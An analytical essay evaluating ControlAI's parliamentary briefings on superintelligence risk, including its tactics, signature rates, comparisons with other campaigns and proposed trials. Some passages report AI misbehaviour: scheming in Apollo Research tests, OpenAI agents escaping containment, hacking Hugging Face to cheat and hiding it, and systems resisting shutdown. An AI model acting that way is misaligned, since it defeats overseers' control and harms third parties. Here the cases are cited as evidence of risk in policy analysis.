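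Two ControlAI staff usually attend, and García Martínez suggests that one can lead with warmth and the other with detail. Before a briefing, they read the parliamentarian's past speeches on AI. García Martínez also learned to accept a coffee when a meeting was running late, because campaigners who rush through their talking points and leave look like salespeople.

The briefers keep about 80% of the pitch fixed and experiment with the rest. They notice when a parliamentarian writes something down, and they try new arguments on staff, who are more candid than their bosses. This is a sensible way to learn what holds lawmakers' attention, but it is less useful for learning what they have understood. The message tests on the public have the same weakness.

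### Names before arguments

The briefing opens with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023 on extinction risk from AI. If García Martínez, a policy adviser with no scientific standing, simply said that AI poses an extinction risk, parliamentarians would ask how and expect proof. García Martínez instead hands them the list of signatories, explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out the heads of the AI companies. Some parliamentarians remark that even Bill Gates signed. García Martínez then admits to having felt the same discomfort on seeing that the people building the technology had signed, asks what is driving their concern, and starts the explanation of AI from that question.

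Attributing the claim to experts is honest and effective, since a lawmaker has good reason to trust Hinton more than a lobbyist and can check the list of signatories. But the list doesn't show how likely the signatories think extinction is, or how many of their colleagues disagree. The briefers also rely on the company heads' authority selectively, since a lawmaker who trusts these executives' judgement on the danger might reasonably ask why they kept building AI.

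Some briefers could speak more in their own voice. ControlAI's only briefer in Canada worked on AI safety in Bengio's research group before taking the job (Ishual, 2026, *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*).

The briefers also cite governments on loss of control. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". They can now also cite the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). However, his government had said in September that a proposed ban on superintelligence was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). A briefer who quoted only the November remark would make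 the government sound closer to ControlAI's position than it is.

### "Grown, not built"

García Martínez next uses the phrase "AI is grown, not built", which means that training produces abilities nobody programmed. This comes before any discussion of loss of control because some parliamentarians initially assume that an engineer must have programmed any misbehaviour.

The phrase is short because lawmakers who support the campaign will have to defend that support to colleagues and constituents, and it won't be enough to say that they heard a compelling pitch. García Martínez would therefore rather give lawmakers a few points they can repeat than a detailed argument they will forget.

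"Grown, not built" is accurate on the main point but understates how much developers control. They choose the training data, decide what the training rewards, and test the result before releasing it. The briefers support the phrase with Amodei's remark on a podcast that people "maybe" understand 3% of how AI systems work. That was an offhand guess, and there is no agreed way to measure such a percentage.

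The briefers then give an example of troubling behaviour. In the early meetings they often cited a December 2024 paper by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The paper showed that leading models could scheme, or secretly pursue a goal their developers didn't want, in situations the researchers had set up to test for it. Some listeners think a scheming system must be conscious or evil, so the briefers explain that it only has to work out that deception would serve its goal.

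Apollo's example relies on obsolete models and artificial tests. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a much stronger one. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. Because this happened to a real company, a sceptical lawmaker can't dismiss it as a laboratory trick. It still falls well short of an irreversible loss of control.

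### Bridges, drugs and aircraft

The case for regulation is that AI companies should have to demonstrate safety before they go ahead, as companies in other high-risk industries already do. Engineers must prove that a bridge can carry several times its maximum expected load, drug companies must run trials, and regulators must certify an aircraft before it takes passengers. García Martínez keeps these examples brief so that the meeting doesn't turn into a conversation about bridges.

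The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the argument depends on how similar AI is to bridges and drugs. Engineers know how steel fails, so a regulator can specify the test in advance. Nobody has an equivalent test for superintelligence, so requiring proof of safety would amount to a ban until someone invents such a test. ControlAI would be happy with a ban, but a lawmaker who agrees with the bridge example may think they are agreeing to inspections. The comparison also leaves out the downsides of strict approval, such as patients waiting longer for a drug that turns out to work.

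### Polls and press cuttings

Polls and newspaper articles give lawmakers a political reason to care. ControlAI commissioned a YouGov poll in which 79% of the British public supported creating an AI regulator and 87% supported requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. The poll is good evidence that a lawmaker can support regulation without annoying constituents, but not that voters want a ban or would punish a lawmaker who ignored the issue.

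Parliamentarians often ask to keep the press cuttings. García Martínez has published eight examples of articles used in meetings, including a report in *The Times* on ChatGPT's scheming and an opinion piece in *Newsweek* on the "race to human extinction". Judging by their headlines, none of the eight argues that the danger is exaggerated.

### What lawmakers sign

The briefing ends with a request to support the campaign statement publicly. The British version has four sentences. The first says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have stated that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ...". The second says that specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, boosts growth, innovation and public services. The third warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The last says the UK can secure the benefits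 and reduce the risks by keeping its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

García Martínez treats a public signature as a verifiable sign that a lawmaker understands the issue, cares about it and wants others to know. Being public matters to the plan because lawmakers take less of a risk by speaking about extinction when colleagues have already done so. ControlAI found that recruiting supporters became easier once it had 40 or 50.

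Staff and MPs who saw a draft advised ControlAI to remove the word "extinction", saying nobody would sign a statement containing it. García Martínez sometimes feared they were right. ControlAI kept the word because experts used it to describe the risk, and because García Martínez wants a lot of evidence before changing a core message, even if many early readers dislike it. Between a third and a half of the lawmakers briefed have since signed, so the advice was wrong. Keeping the word was also more honest, because the campaign exists to address extinction risk and removing it would have hidden that reason from the people being asked for help.

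The text is easier to sign than it looks. By signing the first sentence, a lawmaker agrees only that other people have issued a warning, which is true even if the warning is mistaken. The final request is for regulation, which the government had already promised. A lawmaker could therefore sign while doubting that AI will kill anyone and opposing a ban on superintelligence.

ControlAI wants more than regulation. The strategy behind its briefings, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, includes a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, limits on abilities that could lead to it, such as automated AI research, and licences for advanced AI development. García Martínez says the conversations moved towards prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the problem. This is a normal way to build political support, but it means a British signature from 2025 isn't evidence of support for a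 ban.

Newer versions of the statement are more direct. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada asks the government to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. The German version attributes to experts a warning that AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The experts' sentence from 2023 is weaker, because it asks governments to treat AI as a priority alongside nuclear war and doesn't compare the size of the two risks. (The German version also asked Canada to negotiate the treaty, presumably a copying error.)

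### After the meeting

One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez's explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The briefers now mention possible next steps early in the meeting so that the problem doesn't seem hopeless. A supportive parliamentarian can introduce the briefers to colleagues, sponsor an event, write an article, question a minister or offer to introduce legislation. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has introduced a bill that ControlAI drew up, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

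García Martínez held about 150 meetings up to February 2026, of which 140 were introductory. Some lawmakers will have received emails or met other staff afterwards, but most seem to have had only one proper briefing.

### Objections and replies

ControlAI's briefers have standard replies to the objections parliamentarians often raise. Alon Torres, who prepared materials for meetings with the US Congress, adapted several of these replies for a one-page *Meeting Cheat Sheet* and in doing so made some of them less accurate.

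When told that AI companies are hyping their product, ControlAI's briefers answer that Bengio and Hinton give the same warnings. They add that Hinton left Google to speak out, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This is a good reply to the charge of insincerity, but it doesn't show that the warnings are correct, because people can make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Torres adds that a company seeking investment would play down the risks, but a warning can also be an advertisement, as Serazio points out.

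A lawmaker whose chatbot gives bad recipes may struggle to imagine AI taking over the world. García Martínez responds with examples of troubling AI behaviour, and jokes that one robot doing a backflip is more persuasive than any polished pitch. But examples of troubling behaviour show that AI can misbehave, while the lawmaker doubts that it is capable enough to matter. The trend in capability is a better reply. Torres's printed briefing includes figures from METR, which evaluates AI systems, showing that the length of task AI completes half the time rose from about four minutes in 2023 to 12 hours in early 2026. This is a strong reason not to judge future systems by an old chatbot, though it can't show that superintelligence is close.

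One parliamentarian told ControlAI that a company's board would prevent harm, because that is what boards are for. The briefers respond by asking whether boards always prevent harm, and most people concede that they don't. This reply is sound, but it would be stronger if it explained why boards might fail in this case. Directors answer to the company, and most of the people at risk have no stake in it.

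Torres claims that OpenAI's board "tried to slow down" and was overridden within days. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days, but the board said it dismissed him because he had not been consistently candid with it. The episode shows that a board can lose a fight with its chief executive, but it isn't a clear case of a board trying to slow AI development.

Some lawmakers object that regulation is hopeless, since governments can't even keep videos of suicides off the internet. The briefers reply that this is why governments should act before a technology is released, because nobody can uninvent it afterwards. This explains why acting early is better than acting late, but not why acting early would work. The printed briefing includes the missing reason, which is that training an advanced system takes specialised chips from a small number of suppliers. Inspectors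 could also locate a large data centre much more easily than a video.

Torres also tells volunteers that the drug, nuclear and aviation industries all set standards before deployment. That is wrong for at least drugs and aviation. The US Congress did not require proof that new drugs were safe until 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed about 100 people, and it did not regulate aeroplanes until 1926, when they had been flying for more than twenty years.

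García Martínez answers the objection that China won't stop by saying that racing to build something nobody understands is neither desirable nor inevitable. Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, argues more carefully that a small delay would cost America the race only if a reckless project somehow produced an AI system that shared its makers' values and China was so close behind that three weeks of extra testing would let it overtake. If each condition had a one in ten chance and they were independent, the chance of both would be one in a hundred. Green-Lowe thinks it is more likely that China would also behave responsibly. This is a good defence of testing but a much weaker defence of a long prohibition, because a rival doesn't have to be close behind to catch up over ten years.

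**Experts disagree.** In the cheat sheet, Torres tells volunteers that experts disagree only about how large the risk is, with estimates from 10% to 50%, and that "even the floor is 10%". This is wrong. The median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, so at least half of them gave estimates below 10%. Torres uses the 10% figure to introduce a comparison with an aeroplane that has a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison would work almost as well with 5%, since few people would board that plane either.

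### Other ways to brief a lawmaker

The Center for AI Policy asked for a narrower measure, mandatory audits of the most advanced systems, with a small government office that could block a release if the audit was inadequate. Its staff held half-hour meetings about once a quarter with most of the congressional aides responsible for AI. Green-Lowe thought a global moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect people better if governments could enforce it, but reported that raising the idea led to "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". When staff proposed audits, they were invited back to meet more senior aides.

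ControlAI's success with the word "extinction" contradicts this less than it seems to. The British statement mentioned extinction but called for regulation, whereas the American aides were reacting to a proposed ban. Green-Lowe was also writing in 2025, before Senator Bernie Sanders put a ban on the congressional agenda.

Returning every quarter gives an aide time to think of objections and hear the answers. Unlike ControlAI's briefings, the center's panels included speakers with a range of views. But the panels covered subjects such as AI and music or AI and education, and the center held them mainly to meet new staff, so they didn't necessarily expose anyone to disagreement about extinction.

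The format has changed a lot since 2023. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, discusses the 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held with aides in May and June of that year while working on projects at the Center for AI Safety. Akash usually began by asking whether the aides had any questions. Some wanted to know what a large language model was, and others asked about deepfakes or how to regulate without losing to China. Loss of control was one item in a longer list of dangers. Akash later thought it had deserved more emphasis, and said the same about sudden jumps in AI capabilities in a comment on the account. Many aides asked for draft legislation, which Akash didn't have.

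Akash had also helped draft the one-sentence statement on extinction. Campaigners who cite it are therefore partly citing other campaigners' work, although the signatories were free not to sign.

Torres's materials are designed for 30-minute meetings. The timetable gives five minutes to who is concerned, seven to how AI works and the race to superintelligence, and eight to solutions. In the last eight minutes, the volunteer takes questions and asks the office to support a prohibition through the national security agencies and an international treaty.

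A volunteer using these papers could also mislead an office by accident. Torres's *AI Safety Briefing* (2026) attributes the estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe to Amodei alone on its first page, but to "the CEOs building these systems" on its last. The cheat sheet describes ControlAI's 140 British briefings as congressional ones. Both documents include the claim that a restaurant owner has more legal obligations than an AI developer. Torres supports this comparison by pointing to the lack of federal rules for AI, but much restaurant regulation in America is state or local.

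Other formats are much shorter or much longer. At Evidence Week 2026 in the UK Parliament, researchers had under five minutes to make their case (Wymes, *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament*, 2026). In the US, 28 congressional aides spent three days at Stanford studying the benefits and risks of AI (Akin, *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford*, 2023).

Sanders planned a closed-door session where members of both parties could hear from experts directly, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The speakers were to be Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who took part in an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Unlike a list of names, a session would let lawmakers ask questions, such as how likely Hinton thinks extinction is. All three speakers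 take the danger seriously, so lawmakers would have to find a sceptic elsewhere.

### Do briefings inform or persuade?

These briefings describe the worst outcome of superintelligence and why experts can't rule it out. They give much less attention to experts who think the risk is small, or to what might happen if superintelligence isn't built.

ControlAI can fairly say that it doesn't claim to be neutral. Parliamentarians know they are meeting a campaign group, and several say that technology companies already tell them about the benefits of AI. In that case, a briefing adds another view and doesn't have to cover every side. But the companies are unlikely to supply everything the briefing leaves out. A firm selling AI has little reason to tell a lawmaker about Kapoor and colleagues, who doubt both the companies' predictions and the campaigners'.

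The largest omission is the downsides of a prohibition. The British statement implies that the country can keep the benefits of specialised AI and give up only superintelligence. That may be roughly right for a system that only predicts protein shapes, but it is less clear for a general system that speeds up many kinds of research. A reader of García Martínez's account complained that the statement doesn't explain the difference between specialised AI and superintelligence, since some specialised systems already outperform humans at their own task. Scher and colleagues, who also want a halt, list lost capabilities and economic damage among its downsides, so campaigners can acknowledge these and still argue for a prohibition.

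The appeal to authority is harder to judge. Lawmakers routinely defer to experts, and a member who votes on bridge safety doesn't check the engineering. This works when the experts mostly agree and the question is technical. But experts on AI disagree widely about the risk, and deciding whether to prohibit a technology also involves weighing its benefits, which is the lawmaker's job. The list of signatories is therefore a good reason to listen to the rest of the briefing, but a weak basis for a decision on its own.

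By ControlAI's own standard, supporters need to do more than defer. García Martínez wants them to be able to explain the issue in their own words. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) argues that countries won't make the real sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence without "genuine understanding and conviction". A lawmaker's signature on the British statement doesn't show whether they have either, because someone who understood only the list of names could sign it in good faith.

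Briefers could check what supporters understood, with little effort, by calling them a month later and asking them to explain how people might lose control of an AI system and to give the best argument against a ban. Some supporters would probably do both well, while others might mainly remember that Bill Gates had signed a statement about AI.

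## How do lawmakers respond to briefings?

About half of the British lawmakers who meet with ControlAI sign its campaign statement. That is a high rate for a small group with an unfamiliar message, but some of those who sign may have agreed before the briefing. Few lawmakers accept a meeting, and those who do are probably more sympathetic than the rest. In the United States, where campaigners usually ask for more than is in the British statement, there is less evidence of success and more open scepticism.

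### How many have signed?

In May 2025, after about 70 meetings, ControlAI reported that about one in three of the lawmakers it had met had signed. By 5 May 2026, it had held more than 160 meetings in the UK and gained 125 signatories, according to lgonza and a co-author. Of the lawmakers who didn't already support the campaign before being briefed, about 48.5% signed. There seem to be no later totals, so these figures predate the warnings of September 2026, which may have made recruiting easier.

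The rate may have risen because lawmakers found it safer to sign once 40 or 50 colleagues had done so. Some lawmakers may also have taken months to decide, which could explain part of the rise, since a lawmaker who met the briefers in April 2025 and signed in July would have counted as a refusal in May. ControlAI may also have calculated the two rates differently.

Many of the 125 signatories were not persuaded in a meeting, so dividing 125 by the 160 meetings, which gives 78%, overstates how often meetings succeeded. If all 160 meetings were with different lawmakers who didn't yet support the campaign, a success rate of 48.5% would produce about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so, more than a third of the total, must have come from people who signed by email or agreed before the meeting started, and so needed no briefing from ControlAI's staff.

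lgonza and their co-author attribute only five to ten of these signatures to emails from the public. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, or at least 1,000 for each signature, while briefings produced about one signature for every two meetings.

Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, or 6.6% of its roughly 1,400 members. They were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The other 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which had 279 seats between them. Across all four legislatures, about 7.4% of members had signed. The comparison by lgonza and the co-author gives 8.9% of "all parliamentarians", but they seem to have divided all 125 signatories by Westminster's membership alone. Scotland and Wales held elections two days after the count, so some of the 32 have probably lost their seats or retired.

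### How many did the briefings persuade?

ControlAI says it approached all UK lawmakers, and fewer than one in ten took a meeting. Nobody knows how the others would have responded to a briefing, but an example with invented numbers shows how much their responses could matter.

1. Suppose 100 lawmakers accept a meeting and 48 of them sign afterwards. The apparent persuasion rate is 48%.
2. Suppose 20 of those 48 would have signed anyway if someone had simply emailed them the statement. The briefing then changed the decision of only 28 people, so the true rate for this group is 28%.
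3. Now suppose that lawmakers who decline meetings are less open to the message, and that a briefing would persuade only 10% of them. If one lawmaker in ten accepts a meeting, the rate for the whole parliament would be 0.1 × 28% + 0.9 × 10%, or about 12%.

The figure of 20 people in the second step is a guess, but about 47 lawmakers signed without being persuaded in a meeting, so such people exist. The 10% in the third step is harder to defend. Some lawmakers decline because they are busy or already know the subject, and they might respond as well as those who accept. The sign-up rate could also understate the briefings' influence, because a lawmaker who signs may persuade colleagues whom the briefers never meet.

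A rate of 12% would still be useful to a campaign with about three staff working on the UK Parliament. But at that rate, ControlAI couldn't expect to win the support of half of parliament by holding more meetings, because the lawmakers it hasn't met may be harder to persuade.

### The United States, Canada and Germany

By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across all countries, along with more than 90 US congressional offices, according to Andrea (2026). The total for Canada and Germany had risen from about 50 lawmakers to more than 100 in two months, with one staff member in each country. By May, the Canadian staff member alone had met 100 lawmakers in about nine months.

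ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 "members of Congress and staff" since mid-2025. When lgonza and the co-author counted in May, only 18 of these were members, about 3% of the 535 in Congress. The rest were aides, who can't vote but can pass on what they hear.

Andrea writes that the early results show ControlAI's "playbook can be replicated across borders". The results do show that lawmakers outside Britain will accept a meeting, and the Canadian parliament has since held hearings on superintelligence. But ControlAI doesn't seem to have published a sign-up rate for any of the three countries. The British rate is a poor guide to theirs, because ControlAI asks British lawmakers to support regulation but asks Canadian and American lawmakers to support a prohibition.

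### Is 125 signatures a lot?

To judge the British result, lgonza and a co-author compared it with eight other UK campaigns. They concluded that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians about as fast as any of them, with fewer staff and advantages, and that funding it is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk. The two are not independent of ControlAI, because some of its staff founded their group, Torchbearer Community. ControlAI also supplied data and could comment on a draft. The two disclose these ties and invite criticism.

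Four of the eight campaigns recruited parliamentarians over a fairly definite period, so it is possible to work out their average speed.

| Campaign | Signatories | Time | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask (a climate change law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
| ControlAI | 125 MPs, peers and devolved members | 16 months | 7.8 |
| People's Pledge (an EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 |
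| Zero Hour (a climate and nature bill) | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (opposing net zero policies) | about 50 | 3 years | 1.4 |

ControlAI comes second, but its total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. It recruited about 46 MPs, or 2.9 a month, which is well below the rates for the People's Pledge and the Big Ask and the same as Zero Hour's. ControlAI was therefore unusually fast only if a peer or a member of the Welsh parliament counts the same as an MP. Counting them equally is reasonable for measuring how many people a briefing can persuade, but less so for measuring power, since the Commons can usually override the Lords, and the devolved legislatures don't make Britain's national security policy.

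The other four campaigns provide little evidence about speed. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited local councillors. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counts members of parliamentary groups it has supported over 40 years. The Conservative Environment Network spent 15 years building a group of MPs within one party.

ControlAI had a harder start than most of these campaigns. The Big Ask had 10 to 20 people working on parliament and about 200,000 members of the public writing to their MPs. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, and 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. The comparison is also demanding because the other campaigns were all fairly successful.

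The comparison is weakest in how it rates what lawmakers agreed to. It counts signing ControlAI's British statement as a "high" commitment, equal to backing Zero Hour's bill and above signing the People's Pledge. But Zero Hour's supporters endorse a specific bill, while ControlAI's statement reports a warning by other people and asks the government to keep a promise. A lower rating would be fairer and would make the speed at which lawmakers signed less surprising.

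### Lawmakers who are not convinced

The Center for AI Policy found that proposing a moratorium to American aides could end a meeting quickly. Drastic requests may put lawmakers off more than frightening warnings do, since many British lawmakers signed a statement that warned of extinction but asked only for regulation.

American lawmakers became more receptive in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon issued a warning as he left Anthropic. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. But one House Democrat, a committee's ranking member who spoke anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility.

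This is one person's opinion, but sign-up rates don't show whether a lawmaker who declines to sign after a briefing is still undecided or now trusts the briefers less and may ignore their next email. ControlAI doesn't publish figures that would separate the two. Campaigners would want to know if extinction warnings won over half of an audience but permanently put off a quarter.

The same Democrat supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would be "a waste" for their own staff to learn the subject when a committee could do it for them. Dividing the work this way is sensible in a legislature with thousands of issues to cover. But it is a problem for ControlAI's plan to brief every lawmaker, since some would rather rely on a colleague who has studied AI than study it themselves.

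Republican leaders were more dismissive. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. Johnson said companies could slow themselves down if they wanted to, but that under a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China". President Trump had just called the issue a "hoax". Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, disagreed with Trump but still wanted industry to write the first rules. Tillis may have found it easier to contradict the president because he was about to retire.

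Johnson and Tillis were responding to the news rather than to a briefing, but a briefing that mainly explains why AI is dangerous would not fully answer their objections. A lawmaker could accept that explanation and still agree with Johnson about China, so briefers would also have to show that an international agreement could work.

### The Sanders briefing

Sanders held a private AI briefing for senators on 16 September 2026, with Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra as the planned speakers. In his invitation, he told colleagues that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions" about AI (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). The session was scheduled for one hour, and nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

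The available reactions come from the speakers. Hinton warned as he left that perhaps one year remained to set limits on AI, Fourlis (2026) reported in *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* for the Greek edition of HuffPost. Tegmark said that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington, according to Cirrone (2026) in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*. Tegmark campaigns for a prohibition, so he has an interest in making support appear to be growing.

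No list of the senators who attended seems to be public, and none of them seems to have said publicly what they learned. An AI-generated summary attached to Fourlis's article says Senator Rand Paul objected to a proposal by Hinton. The summary probably confuses the briefing with a dispute on the Senate floor that evening, so it isn't good evidence that Paul attended the briefing.

In that dispute, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to pass a bill requiring AI companies to have a "kill switch" for rogue AI, and Paul blocked it. According to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Kennedy said there was "no appetite in my caucus" to act. Paul said it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a day without hearing from the people who work in it. Kennedy had used a procedure that any one senator can block, so the result shows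 almost nothing about the views of the other 98 senators, including any who had just heard Hinton.

Later events don't show what the briefing achieved either. A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but Sanders had announced the plan before the briefing. Separate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). An election was five weeks away, so the talks might have stalled however good the briefing was.

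### What does a signature show?

Politeness probably explains some of the signatures on ControlAI's statement, but not most of them. Refusing a small request is awkward after two friendly people have given up their time to answer questions. But about half of the briefed lawmakers refuse, and dozens of others signed without a briefing. Signing is also public, so a lawmaker who signs may later have to defend it to a journalist.

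Party convenience may explain more. Labour promised binding regulation of the most powerful AI models in its 2024 manifesto, so Labour MPs could sign without breaking with party policy. Conservatives could sign to point out that the Labour government hadn't kept its promise. This would help explain why support crosses party lines, which campaigners usually present as a sign of how serious the issue is. A breakdown of signatories by party and date would help test this explanation. For example, if Labour MPs became less willing to sign as the government moved away from its promise, party loyalty probably mattered.

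A signature also doesn't show that a lawmaker changed their mind about policy. Nobody seems to have asked these lawmakers what they thought about regulation before the meeting, and many may have already supported it, as most of the British public does. ControlAI's 48.5% figure excludes lawmakers who already backed its campaign, but not those who already agreed with its request.

The number of lawmakers who go further than signing the statement is a better measure of conviction. In March 2026, 11 MPs co-sponsored an amendment on emergency shutdown powers for AI, which Alex Sobel had drafted with ControlAI's input. Even if all 11 had signed the statement, they would be only about a quarter of the MPs who had signed by May. In September, The Next Web reported that 70 UK lawmakers wanted a ban on superintelligence, far fewer than the 125 who had signed the milder statement. Some supporters may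 not have been asked, so these numbers don't prove that the rest lacked conviction.

A lawmaker's signature doesn't show how well they understand the risks of superintelligence. Andrea writes that ControlAI often meets lawmakers who have never heard of these risks and who support the campaign by the end of the meeting. ControlAI presents this as evidence that its method works, but it is also a reason to doubt how informed the support is, since these lawmakers have had less than an hour to learn about the subject. They may well be right to sign, because asking for regulation of a possible danger doesn't require certainty. But deciding whether to permit or prohibit superintelligence should require a better understanding than signing does.

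### In their own words

Asking lawmakers to explain the risk tests their understanding better than asking them to sign a statement, and a few have explained it in public. At a 2023 Senate hearing, a senator described loss of control to three expert witnesses, giving the example of an AI device "in effect programmed to resist any turning off" (*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*). This gets the main danger right, but "programmed" suggests that an engineer put the resistance there, which is the misconception that ControlAI's briefers try to correct. The words "in effect" may mean that the senator knew otherwise and was simplifying. A follow-up question would have settled it, but a signature would not have shown what the senator understood or might have misunderstood.

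In 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised an earlier briefing that attendees called "AI 101". Afterwards Kennedy told reporters that AI can improve our lives "if it doesn't kill us first", according to the Washington Examiner's *‘AI 101’ briefing draws strong interest from senators*. Three years later, arguing for his kill-switch bill, he warned that an AI model could become "the Terminator", as The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reports.

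Kennedy clearly remembered the danger and acted on it, though three years of news probably influenced him more than one briefing did. His Terminator comparison doesn't explain why a real AI system would turn against people. His solution also depends on the off switch working. Hinton told CNN that week that a kill switch won't work in the long run, and a capable enough system might stop people from using it. A kill switch could still be worth having for weaker systems, and Kennedy may see it as a first step.

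Paul's reply showed some understanding too. He asked whether every search engine and every tool for prescribing drugs would need a shutdown switch. A good bill should define which systems it covers. Someone who counted only supporters would record Kennedy as a success and Paul as a failure, even though Paul had raised a real problem with the proposal.

A speech is weaker evidence of a lawmaker's understanding when campaigners helped to prepare it, as ControlAI did for Lord Fairfax. He may understand the subject very well, but unprepared answers to a sceptical colleague would be better evidence.

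### How could someone test a briefing?

A randomised trial could separate the effect of a briefing from the views lawmakers already hold. The simplest design would use a waiting list. Suppose 200 lawmakers agree to a meeting. Researchers would brief 100 of them, chosen at random, straight away and ask the other 100 to wait six months. Both groups would receive the campaign statement by email at the same time. If 48 of the briefed lawmakers and 20 of those on the waiting list signed within the six months, the briefing would have raised the signing rate by 28 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The campaign would give up very little, because everyone would eventually get a briefing.

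Researchers should measure more than signatures. An interviewer with no connection to the campaign could test how well briefed and unbriefed lawmakers understand the risks and ask whether they would support a ban if China refused to join. The interviewer shouldn't know who had been briefed. Researchers could also count speeches and written questions in the parliamentary record, which wouldn't require busy lawmakers to agree to an interview.

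A more ambitious trial would add a third group, whose briefing included a sceptic such as Gary Marcus. If these lawmakers gave better answers and signed almost as often as the others, campaigners could include sceptics without losing many signatures. If far fewer signed, it would mean that the usual briefing works in large part because it leaves out sceptics' arguments.

The main practical problem with a waiting-list trial is that lawmakers talk to one another. ControlAI's briefers ask each person they meet to recommend colleagues, so a lawmaker on the waiting list might hear the arguments from a colleague, which would make the briefing look less effective than it is. Researchers could reduce this problem by assigning close colleagues to the same group, but they would then need more lawmakers. The trial would also cover only lawmakers who accept meetings. To learn about the rest, researchers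 would have to randomise the invitations and compare everyone invited, including those who never replied, with everyone not invited.

Randomised trials of briefings are feasible, since Schiff and Schiff have randomised emails to American state legislative offices. ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, more than a trial with a waiting list would need. Nobody seems to have run one, perhaps because a campaign that believes time is short doesn't want to delay half of its meetings. But ControlAI's briefers can't meet everyone at once, so many lawmakers already have to wait, and choosing the order at random would have little downside.

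## Does awareness lead to limits on AI development?

Warnings about superintelligence have led to debates, hearings and bills, but apparently not to any national law limiting its development in Britain, Canada or the United States. In Britain and the United States, the politicians who decide what gets a vote have mostly been unconvinced or had other priorities. In the US Congress, Democrats will take over those decisions in January 2027 because they won both chambers in the November midterm elections. Several Democratic senators now want to restrict AI systems that improve themselves, which would limit development.

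### From a warning to a law

Five things usually have to happen before a warning about AI leads to a law. People have to hear the warning (awareness), conclude that the government should limit AI (preference), and care enough to act on that view (salience). Then someone who controls the legislative timetable has to schedule a bill for debate and a vote (a place on the agenda), and enough lawmakers have to vote for it (a majority).

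Opponents need to stop a proposal at only one step, so a campaign can succeed at most of them and still fail to get a law passed. If a warning had a 60% chance of getting through each step, it would have about an 8% chance of leading to a law. But the steps don't always come in this order. ControlAI's briefings try to win over lawmakers before most voters care about the issue, and a sudden shock can put the issue on the agenda within days.

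By the autumn of 2026, 58% of American voters opposed building superintelligence. But in June, only about 1% called AI the country's most important problem.

### Britain debates a moratorium

Campaigners got the House of Lords to discuss superintelligence at least four times between 8 January and 3 February 2026, but this didn't change the government's policy. Lord Fairfax opened the first debate by calling superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity", according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. Lord Goldsmith, another Conservative, agreed that AI could transform medicine but said it would be "mad" to ignore the dangers (Hansard, *AI Systems*, 2026). On 29 January Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence, and he thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support, according to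 Hansard.

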